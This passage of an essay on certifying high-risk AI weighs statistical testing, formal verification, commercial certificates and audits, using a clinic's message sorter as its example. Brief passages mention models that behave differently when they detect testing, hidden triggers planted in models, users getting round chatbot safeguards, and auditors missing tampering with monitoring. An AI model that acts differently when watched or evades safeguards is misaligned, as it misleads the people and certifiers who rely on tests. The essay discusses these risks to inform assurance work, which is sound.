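If the judge accepts 99% of good replies, rejects 90% of bad ones and accepts 98.9% of replies overall, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.989 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.9 − 1), or 99.89%. That is about one dangerous reply in 890, which meets the requirement. But if the judge's acceptance rate for good replies was mismeasured by just 0.2 percentage points and is really 98.8%, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of more than 100%.

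*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the pass mark. The laboratory measures the judge's errors on a small sample labelled by people. The judge then labels a large sample, and the product passes only if the judge flags a clearly smaller share of outputs than it would if the product failed at exactly the permitted rate. In one illustration with a permitted failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels combined with 10,000 from a good enough judge work better than the human labels alone.

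When the limit is one failure in 500, the method is much less useful. The judge described above would flag 1% of the replies from a perfect program and 1.178% of those from a program exactly at the limit. The laboratory has to tell these two figures apart. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label about 8,400 good replies to measure the false alarms precisely enough for a perfect program to pass even half the time. Having people check 1,497 replies without using the judge would be cheaper.

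### Testing on a random sample of real cases

Even perfect graders can't make up for test cases that don't resemble the job. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions of inputs in testing and in later use must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software that stops its normal work and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier sensibly leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating record, so the record shows no failures. But a customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination during normal use will have failures.

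Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, turn this condition into a proposal for certification. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and the other two are machine-learning researchers. They objected that the draft AI Act required huge amounts of documentation but set no testable level of quality. What they call functional trustworthiness depends on an exact definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a test on cases drawn at random from that domain.

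The definition has to describe how to draw one case at a time, clearly enough that engineers who had no part in the development would understand it the same way. For the sorter, the procedure might be to pick a general practice in Ireland at random, then a day in the past year, then one message in English that an adult patient sent through the website that day.

Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets, even those carefully assembled by experts. If a fixed set decides who may sell a product, information about it will eventually reach the people who train the products, and the results will become meaningless. They also reject rules that training data must be "representative", because what matters is the finished system's performance, which only a test can show. They allow a laboratory to sample dangerous cases more heavily and adjust the result, provided it can justify the mathematics.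 Doctors testing the sorter could then read far fewer messages by concentrating on those that mention the chest, breathing or bleeding, as long as they also read some of the rest.

Testing on a labelled sample seems to be the right basis for a certificate that states a failure rate. It is expensive because every product needs a new sample with new labels.

### Whether an open-ended system has a domain

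Patients write to their clinic whether or not a sorter reads their messages, so a laboratory can sample the messages without involving the sorter. It can't do the same for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because users can ask about anything and what they write next depends on the assistant's last reply.

Nessler and colleagues think typical first prompts could still form a certifiable domain. For example, a laboratory could sample the opening questions that people in Austria asked about medicines in May and count the wrong answers. After the first prompt, an unsatisfied user rephrases and tries again, which amounts to searching the model for a particular output. An attacker does the same with malicious intent, and a random sample of ordinary prompts does not predict what such a search will find. They suggest a narrower requirement that random tests can check, which is that the assistant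 should not produce unethical material nobody asked for.

Agents that keep notes between tasks add another difficulty. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a customer who wants to use an operating system's long record of trouble-free hours as evidence. They count the whole period from start-up to shutdown as one test, because earlier events can affect later ones while the system is running. By the same reasoning, six months of an agent running without a reset counts as one test, however many tasks it completed. Its maker could get more tests by clearing its memory between tasks, but the certificate would then cover only an agent whose memory is cleared between tasks.

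So an open-ended system has a domain only for the uses that someone picks out in advance, and the certificate would cover only those uses.

### Guarantees that need fewer assumptions about the model

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about new cases without assuming anything about how the model works. For the sorter, the laboratory could collect 499 urgent messages and note the probability the model gave to "today" for each. Suppose the lowest was 3%. The system would then put a message in the "today" pile whenever the model gives that label at least 3%. If the next urgent message comes from the same source as the other 499, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 500. Its chance of having the lowest probability, and so of missing the pile, is at most one in 500.

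That is a third of the 1,497 messages in the earlier calculation, but the guarantee is weaker. The one-in-500 rate is an average over all the sets of 499 messages that the laboratory might have collected. With any particular set, there is up to a 37% chance that the true miss rate is higher. To reduce that chance to 5%, the laboratory would again need 1,497 messages.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If the laboratory had used all messages instead of only urgent ones, the system could get every urgent message wrong and still meet a 98% guarantee, because urgent messages make up only 2% of the total. The method also doesn't limit the size of the "today" pile, and a weak model might put nearly everything in it. Feng and colleagues note that such guarantees require exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases must be interchangeable with the old ones. If patients start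 dictating their messages, the guarantee no longer holds.

Certified robustness is a guarantee about small, defined changes to one input. Suppose a message has 20 words and each word has seven permitted substitutes. That makes 8²⁰ versions, or more than a billion billion, which is too many to test one by one. But words enter the model as lists of numbers, so a program can replace each number with a range that covers all the permitted substitutes, then carry the ranges through the network's calculations. If the lowest possible score for the label "today" is above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted version can change the label.

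The drawback is that the ranges widen at every layer, because the program has to allow for worst cases that could never occur together. In a large network they often end up overlapping, which proves nothing either way. Another approach, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, the vote can't change for any alteration smaller than

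σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this is 0.58. For a photograph of a rash with brightness values from 0 to 1, that is enough to cover a change of about half the full range in a single value, or a tiny change in all of them. In practice p is itself an estimate from a finite number of runs.

Neither kind of certified robustness shows that the original label was correct. They also don't cover a patient who describes the same pain in a completely different sentence.

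### Proofs about the system and its surroundings

Formal verification goes further and proves that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. Nessler and colleagues restrict its use for neural networks to special cases where someone can state the required function explicitly. Nobody has a formula for "urgent", but an engineer could write a rule that every message containing the words "chest pain" goes to "today", enforce it with a few lines of ordinary code that run after the model, and prove that the code works. The proof would hold for any model, but it wouldn't cover patients who describe the symptom in other words, such as "my chest feels funny".

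*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to prove much more than this. The approach needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The result may be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

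The case against relying on testing is that testers can miss serious failures, and that someone could plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Theory has helped in other fields, such as bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers understood bridges better, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade.

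Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles without a test driver's intervention suggests a failure rate probably below one in a million miles. This seems to overstate the evidence. A car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of such a run, and at 95% confidence the run rules out only rates above about three per million miles.

The main objection is that the proof is about the world model, not the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic's example, the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain design errors, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way.

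Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. A model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact figure, and this may be enough to prove that nothing melts. Engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup when the observations no longer fit the model.

This answer is reasonable for machines with well-understood physics and a safe state to return to, but it works badly for the sorter. A conservative world model would have to include the possibility that almost any message might come from someone having a heart attack, so the only provably safe sorter would be one that labels everything "today".

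In their reply, supporters concede that existing verified systems are simpler than the ones they have in mind, and that building them takes a great deal of labour. They expect AI to do much of that work. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, so this expectation looks more plausible than it did. But the critics objected mostly to the world model, and producing proofs faster doesn't answer that objection.

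### Certifying the answer instead of the model

Some tasks don't require a stated failure rate, because each output can be checked. Suppose a model writes a proof of a mathematical conjecture, and the proof passes Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The result is then correct regardless of how often the model is wrong about other things. A model could fail 99 times in 100 and still be useful, because Lean would reject the failures.

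When a proof checker such as Lean verifies a model's proofs, it is the checker that has to be certified, and it is much smaller than the model and does the same thing every time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof even if the theorem is the wrong one.

The approach suits high-risk tasks where a good answer is hard to find but can be checked against a written rule. For example, a model might write control software for railway signals, and a verifier could check that the software never gives two trains a green light for the same stretch of track. A model might also suggest doses for an infusion pump, and a certified program could refuse any dose above the limit for the patient's weight. That program would not prevent a dose that is within the limit but wrong for the patient.

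For most of the uses in Annex III to the AI Act, no program can check the answer against a rule. It takes judgement to decide whether an essay deserves a B, whether an applicant would do the job well or whether a patient needs help today. Electricity supply is a partial exception. A model could propose how to reroute power around a fault, and a checker could confirm that no line would exceed its rated load. But the checker relies on its data about the network, and it could pass a plan because the data still shows a line as in service after a crew disconnected it that morning.

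## What existing certificates cover and how long they hold

The company that sells the message sorter can already buy a certificate to show its customers without 1,497 error-free tests on urgent messages. The certificate's value to a clinic depends on what the certifier examined and whether the sorter has changed since.

### Certificates for how a company manages AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the standard requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies audit companies and award the certificates. Since 2025, these bodies have had a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006. In January 2026, the UK's accreditation service accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) for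 this work, the first body accredited under the service's scheme. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* also lists a Dutch accreditation. AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their activities.

KPMG (2026) describes a three-year audit cycle. In the first year, auditors read the company's documents and then check that its staff do what the documents describe. They return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit in the fourth year starts a new cycle. *ISO/IEC 42006* (iTeh, 2025) also requires certifiers to have procedures for special audits and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate.

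An auditor at the sorter's maker might ask who is responsible for misplaced messages, read the risk assessment, go through the complaints and check that staff retested the sorter after its last change. The auditor would not have to run any messages through the sorter. If the maker had decided to tolerate one misplaced urgent message in 100, and had properly measured and recorded the error rate, it could pass the audit even though the clinic wants no more than one in 500.

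The certificate may not cover the people who build the sorter, so a buyer needs to read its scope first. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified organisation can be a single department. According to *ISO/IEC 42001* by ANAB, a US accreditation body, the standard also applies to producers, providers and users of AI, so the clinic could hold its own certificate.

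The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, criticises early AI management standards for focusing on how organisations make decisions without specifying what those decisions should achieve, such as safety, efficiency or profit. It argues that governments must set these aims because otherwise certifiers won't know what to look for.

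*AI Certification: Empirical Investigations into Possible Cul-De-Sacs and Ways Forward*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber of the Fraunhofer research organisation, summarises two studies of people who build and assess AI in Germany. In the first, companies asked for more specific rules, with concrete tools and clearly defined thresholds. In the second, 15 experts said in interviews that explanation methods can reveal errors such as bias but can't show whether a model is safe to use. Fresz and colleagues expect certification to rely mainly on examining how a company develops its AI.

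### The CertX scheme

The Swiss certification company CertX and Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) tried to connect general requirements to specific tests in a project that ran from November 2022 to December 2024, according to ZHAW's *certAInty*. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes the resulting scheme. The team analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, and identified 95 technical methods for testing models. It then listed objectives, each with "means of compliance", which can be a process the applicant must follow, a document it must keep or a technical method it must apply. The scheme has 29 objectives and 53 means of compliance for transparency, and 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance for reliability.

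Under one transparency objective, the applicant must identify and document methods that meet the system's stated needs for explanation and suit the audience. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, the applicant must accompany the output with the branch taken. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, it must name the most relevant attributes, for instance those with the largest coefficients.

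These checks suit simple models because the calculation is itself the explanation. Suppose an old triage program adds 3 points for chest pain, 2 for breathlessness and 1 for fever, and puts any message with at least 3 points in the "today" pile. Anyone can add up the points to see why a message went there. Even here, the largest coefficient is only a rough guide to the reason, because a message that reports breathlessness and fever but no chest pain also gets 3 points.

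A language model has no decision branches to list, and none of its billions of weights represents chest pain, so the checks that remain for the sorter mostly concern documentation. Its maker could truthfully write that the sorter gives nurses a sentence of reasons, and this would satisfy the first check whether or not the reasons were faithful. The scheme calls for statistical and human evaluation of explanation methods, which could include tests like those of Mayne and colleagues, but someone would have to add them to the scheme.

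The reliability objectives transfer better. The applicant has to choose and justify performance metrics for each task and state the performance it expects. The certifier then considers ordinary inputs, inputs with larger disturbances, and inputs from outside the intended domain. For the sorter, these might be typical messages, badly garbled ones and messages in Welsh. The weak point is that the applicant defines the expected performance.

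Forster and colleagues tried the scheme on two image systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They acknowledged that language models would need new requirements and methods. ZHAW reports that CertX has since based its own work on the framework. CertX now belongs to the testing company SGS, whose *CertX Selected for the EU’s EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025) names it as the main assessor in a three-year project on reliable generative AI, with trials in cars, service robots and cybersecurity. The project may well produce new checks, but SGS's announcement did not include any.

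### Certifying an application with several acceptable behaviours

A conventional test compares an output with the one correct result, which doesn't work well for a language model because several different responses may be acceptable. In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026), a study led from the University of Milan, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose that a certification authority map the acceptable behaviours beforehand. An accredited laboratory would then test the application by following whichever of the mapped routes it takes.

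For example, the sorter could acceptably label a message about chest pain "today", or decline to sort it and alert a nurse. The laboratory then checks that the message reaches the right pile or that the alert reaches the nurse. If the sorter labels the message "routine", the laboratory has no further step to follow, and the result can't count towards a certificate.

The map is a hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can join one set of points to another set, rather than only one point to another. The authority can therefore require several checks to succeed together before the laboratory moves on. Each point is a verification step, which specifies a part of the application and how to collect evidence about it. A rule attached to the step determines the next arrow based on that evidence.

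The steps fall into four groups, which cover the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses, and what it produces, such as a file or a decision. The laboratory works through the steps and removes any that failed or that it never reached. If at least one complete route to the final judgement remains, the authority issues a certificate containing the map and the evidence.

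When developers keep their training secret, as many do, the authority skips the steps on original training or judges them from documents alone. But in one of the paper's illustrations, evidence about training and adaptation is enough for the final judgement, so an application could pass without anyone examining its output.

The researchers tried the process on software that assesses the security of cloud systems. They assessed each of the software's three parts for a different property.

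| Part of the software | Property | Rule for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends which security checks to run | Makes the same choices when the list is in a different order | A limit set by the authority | On average, 52% to 76% of choices changed, depending on the model |
| Explains the results to non-experts | Readability | For each result, at least one of five explanations meets the limit on each of two reading scores | Failed with all four versions of the instructions |
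| Writes files that set up the checks | Security | At least one of ten files has three required protections | One model passed with all four versions of the instructions, another with two |

In the first part, four models chose between 3 and 15 checks from lists of 10 to 100, then chose again after the researchers shuffled the list. With lists of 50 or more, DeepSeek-R1 changed 85% of its choices on average. Two random selections would differ by about 88%, so its choices were hardly more stable than chance. The 85% figure may exaggerate the effect of order. All the checks were suitable for cloud systems, so the model had little reason to prefer one over another, and the published procedure doesn't include repeating the request without shuffling the list.

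The authority can also choose not to set a limit. The paper describes a certificate for the application built on a Mistral model, which changed 64% of its choices when the order changed (an order bias of 0.64). This evidence would be useful to a buyer, but someone who read only "resilience to order bias" would think the application was resilient.

The readability test shows that certification can be refused. The explanations had short enough words and sentences, but too many of the words were unfamiliar, with average scores of 11.4 to 12.2, above the limit of 8.99. The test doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, so a clear but false one would pass.

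The security rule is the most worrying of the three. With one version of the instructions, CodeLlama produced a secure file in only one of ten attempts and still passed. Passing it could be reasonable if the finished product wrote ten files and a program picked a secure one, but the certificate would have to cover that program too. Otherwise, the same rule would pass a sorter that handled a message about chest pain correctly in only one of ten tries.

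A strict authority could avoid these problems by setting limits and counting every run, but it would still have to write out all the acceptable behaviours by hand. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant burden, and they leave the rules for a certificate's life cycle to future work.

### A commercial certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers the AI agent itself. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports more than 50 controls under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Explainability and predictability are not among them.

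According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1, AIUC's staff help the applicant fill any gaps and then test the agent with adversarial scenarios. They look for invented facts, leaked data, harmful outputs, unsafe use of tools, and obedience to hostile instructions hidden in the agent's input. The auditor then reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors also examine the production code, settings and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

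If a system handled 3,000 independent adversarial prompts without a failure, that would support an upper limit of about one failure in 1,000 on prompts of that kind. This is useful evidence about attacks, but it doesn't measure the failure rate on ordinary patients' messages, which is what the clinic means by reliability.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now recognises certified companies in its registry. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that companies can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.

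Zeltser's main concern is independence. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", also decides what to submit. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their own company would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This gives AIUC an incentive to test properly, but only for failures that lead to insurance claims, and misleading explanations seldom do.

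### What fits the existing accreditation system

AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas a certifier of ISO/IEC 42001 can get accreditation from a national body. Kuch and Kirmes, from the German one, think that product certification fits the existing system as well. A product certifier combines several activities:

| Object | How a certifier can examine it |
|---|---|
| The organisation | Audit |
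| Data | Inspection or laboratory testing |
| The model | Inspection, validation of claims or laboratory testing |
| Software and hardware | Inspection or laboratory testing |
| The whole system | Product certification, followed by surveillance |

They think certifiers can use these methods to assess transparent systems, such as those that follow written rules, with some certainty. For deep neural networks, monitoring the product in use becomes a crucial part of the certification scheme. They want schemes written for particular sectors and technologies.

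A scheme to certify AI that sorts a clinic's messages could combine an audit of the maker, an inspection of the test messages, a laboratory test of the miss rate and regular checks at the clinic. Accreditors would recognise each of these activities, but the scheme would still need an agreed test and threshold. The EU's first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286, supplies neither.

Accreditation of AI-specific inspection has begun elsewhere. CanadianSME's *SGS with CertX Now Offering Expanded Digital Trust Services*, a company announcement, describes an inspection laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA as the first of its kind with US accreditation. The laboratory combines checks of functional safety, cybersecurity and AI.

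### When the product changes

A certificate may last one to three years, but GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2. If the sorter's maker rents its model from another company, that company could also change the model or its filters without changing the name, and the clinic would see the same screen as before. The CertX scheme includes software that repeats the tests whenever the developer's code or data changes, but a change by the company supplying the model would not trigger the tests.

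The delay before the next test can matter a lot. The clinic receives about six urgent messages a day. Suppose an update raises the sorter's miss rate from one in 500 to one in 50. If the update happens on a random day, the next quarterly test is about six weeks away on average, and the sorter will misplace about five urgent messages before then. With annual tests, the average wait is six months, and the sorter will misplace about 22.

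A small test can catch a change this large. If a laboratory keeps 150 urgent messages secret and runs them through the sorter every week, a sorter that misses one in 50 has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake. A sorter that still misses only one in 500 has a 26% chance of doing so, so a single mistake should lead to a larger test rather than immediate withdrawal of the certificate. The maker could also require its supplier to keep the model fixed, and secure hardware of the kind Schnabl and colleagues built could confirm that the model is the certified one.

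Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In the Milan experiment, the researchers gave CodeLlama four versions of its instructions. From the least to the most detailed version, it produced 0, 4, 1 and 0 secure files out of ten. Ten attempts per version are too few to give exact rates. Still, a certificate that named only the model would cover both the version that produced four secure files and the two that produced none. A certificate therefore has to list the model version, instructions, settings, filters and tools.

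Repeating the full assessment after every edit would be too expensive. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The rule works well for a lift, because an engineer can usually tell which repairs affect safety, but nobody can tell whether a new line of instructions affects a language model's miss rate without testing it.

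One way to check whether an update has made the system worse is to run the old and new versions on the same 20,000 past messages. If 300 labels change, doctors need to read only those 300, because the versions agree on the rest and so are either both right or both wrong. If the new version corrects 12 mistakes and makes 10 new ones, it is slightly better on those messages. The certifier could set a limit on new mistakes in advance and require a full assessment if the new version exceeds it.

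### When the test goes out of date

A product can stay the same while people start using it differently. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude.ai app were about elections or voting during one week in the run-up to the vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%. A laboratory that drew 1,000 conversations at random from the earlier week would have found about five on the subject, far too few to assess how well the app handles voting questions.

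A maker can keep retaking a test even if each attempt uses a fresh random sample, which Nessler and colleagues want because fixed tests leak. If a sorter exactly at the permitted limit has a 5% chance of passing, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts with new messages each time is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A certifier therefore has to count failed attempts, including those at other laboratories, and require stronger evidence from repeat applicants.

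A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, as agents could tell with the GAIA benchmark. A sorter could probably recognise laboratory messages if they were all neatly typed and arrived in one batch at three in the morning. Even 1,497 clean results would then show only how it behaves when tested.

Doctors could avoid this problem by grading a random sample of messages that the sorter has already handled, instead of giving it a test. This is a small version of the continuous auditing that some researchers propose for frontier developers, and it would also detect changes in the messages patients send. It can't replace testing before sale, because the first mistakes it finds will already have affected patients.

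### Testing the product that people use

A test of AI on voting questions shows how easily a laboratory can examine the wrong product. The Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) described the test, in which experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 said that voters in California could vote by text message and invented a service for this. The testers had used the companies' developer interfaces, and they acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections.

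Meta's objection is fair if the claim is about a public chatbot, but weaker if another company has built a voter-information service on Llama 2, because that service's users would get the model's answers with whatever protection the company had added.

These models are old, but the question of what exactly to test still matters because current chatbots still make mistakes about voting. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. It judged that 12% could seriously mislead voters. Two answers from Muse Spark gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

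Anthropic's safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information. If a safeguard like this is built into a company's app rather than the model, a test through the developer interface will miss it and make the app look worse than it is, while a test of the app will make other products built on the same model look better than they are.

The same thing could happen with the sorter. Suppose its maker adds a filter that sends every message containing "chest pain" to the "today" pile, and a laboratory certifies the model and filter together. The clinic's booking software then connects directly to the model and bypasses the filter. The certificate is accurate for the combination the laboratory tested, but the clinic is using the model without the filter. To avoid this, the laboratory could type its test messages into the clinic's web form and check which pile they arrive in.

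## What counts as enough assurance for high-risk uses

Suppose a laboratory has sent 1,497 urgent messages through the clinic's own web form and the sorter has misplaced none. Some people would let the clinic start using the sorter. Others would first want to know how the model decides, or what its developer hasn't disclosed. Still others would keep it away from patients for now. They mostly agree that the evidence is limited, but disagree about what to do in the meantime.

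### Using only models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An added explanation can't match the opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. And if the two agree in 90% of cases, the user can't tell in which cases they differ.

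Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see at once that these rules ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

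Rudin considers a rule that would ban deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

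Rudin's best evidence comes from structured data, such as ages and numbers of arrests, so it may not apply to the sorter, which reads free text. Nobody can list every way a patient might describe chest pain. But the clinic could replace the message box with a form that asks about chest pain, breathlessness and fever, and add up points for the answers. Under Rudin's weaker rule, the sorter's maker would have to report how many urgent cases such a form misses.

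That comparison would be inexpensive and worth making. If the form missed one urgent case in 500, the rate allowed for the sorter, the clinic would have little reason to buy the sorter. If it missed one in 50, because people whose chest "feels funny" don't tick "chest pain", even Rudin's stricter rule would permit the language model. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. For open-ended text, that claim is much harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

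### Relying on measured performance

Many doctors take almost the opposite view. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) examined how explanation methods fail when a doctor has to make a decision about an individual patient, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

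Medicine offers a strong precedent for relying on evidence of accuracy without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The philosopher London, whose argument is discussed in *“Just” accuracy?*, holds that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works and that accuracy backed by empirical evidence matters most. Explanations may even do harm by making wrong predictions harder to recognise, according to experimental evidence cited in *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision software. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

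*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the critics' reply that the effects found in a drug trial often carry over to ordinary use, but a model's performance can drop badly at another hospital in the same city. Supporters of validation can answer that this is a reason to test the model at the second hospital, not to demand explanations. That seems right for ordinary differences between hospitals, but it doesn't address dormant faults, which tests of predictions alone can miss.

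Supporters of this view would like every system to have a record like that of Waymo's driverless cars. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If a type of failure had never happened in that distance, the rule of three would put its rate below about one in 90 million miles.

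On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The record is still good evidence about injuries on the mix of roads where the cars have driven. But it is an average over 270 million miles, which a few freeway closures barely affect. A count of injury crashes also leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures nobody.

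### Arguing a case from imperfect evidence

An assurance case links claims to evidence and states the remaining doubts, so readers can see how much each piece of evidence has to support. Bisconti and Galisai recommend this form for AI. They want providers to trace each hazard to a control and each control to a test, and to list the functions nobody has tested yet. Where nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing the product in stages.

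For the clinic, the main claim might be that no more than one urgent message in 500 will wait until a later day. The case for it could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter misplaces no more than one urgent message in 500 | No mistakes on 1,497 urgent messages drawn at random from similar clinics | A new illness, or a new way of writing |
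| The clinic uses the version that the laboratory tested | Matching fingerprints, and test messages sent through the web form | Booking software that bypasses a filter |
| Messages outside the tested conditions go straight to a nurse | Tests of the code that detects other languages, photographs and messages about children | A parent who writes as if they were the patient |
| Staff will notice if the sorter gets worse | A nurse rereads a tenth of the two lower piles, chosen at random | A sample that is too small |
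| The case stays up to date | A rule, written in advance, on which changes require new tests | A supplier that changes the model without saying so |

An assessor challenges the case by questioning whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the assessor should reject the table's row on the nurse's rereading, because it would reveal a rise in missed urgent messages too slowly. The clinic gets only about six urgent messages a day. If the sorter's miss rate rose to one in 50, it would misplace one about every eight days, and the nurse would find a tenth of those. On average, she would find the first after about 12 weeks, by which time the sorter would have misplaced about ten.

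The maker could then offer a weekly test on 150 urgent messages that it has never seen, which would expose such a change much sooner. The assessor might ask who keeps those messages secret, and whether the doctors who labelled the 1,497 messages could see the sorter's labels while they worked. If they could, some may have accepted those labels too readily.

The main risk with safety cases is that a skilled writer can produce a persuasive one for almost anything. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, but it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

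Supporters can reply that a written case at least let the review identify what had gone wrong, which a bare certificate would not have done. I would add a condition that Bisconti and Galisai also stress, that assessors need a common template and vocabulary to challenge the logic.

 Developing such templates will take time, because people have to try them on many different products.

### Auditing the company behind the model

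The sorter's maker can only include what it knows in its assurance case, and it may know little about the model it rents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors therefore have to use internal information to examine the companies that develop the most capable models. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part, such as a single model, and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, the version an auditor tests may have different filters from the one customers get.

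Companies' own audit teams don't solve this problem. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
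|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a system from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, training and test logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
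| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models with white-box access, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's word. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that customers get the model the company tested. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting. Only the two highest levels are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. At level 3, someone other than the company has to pay the auditors.

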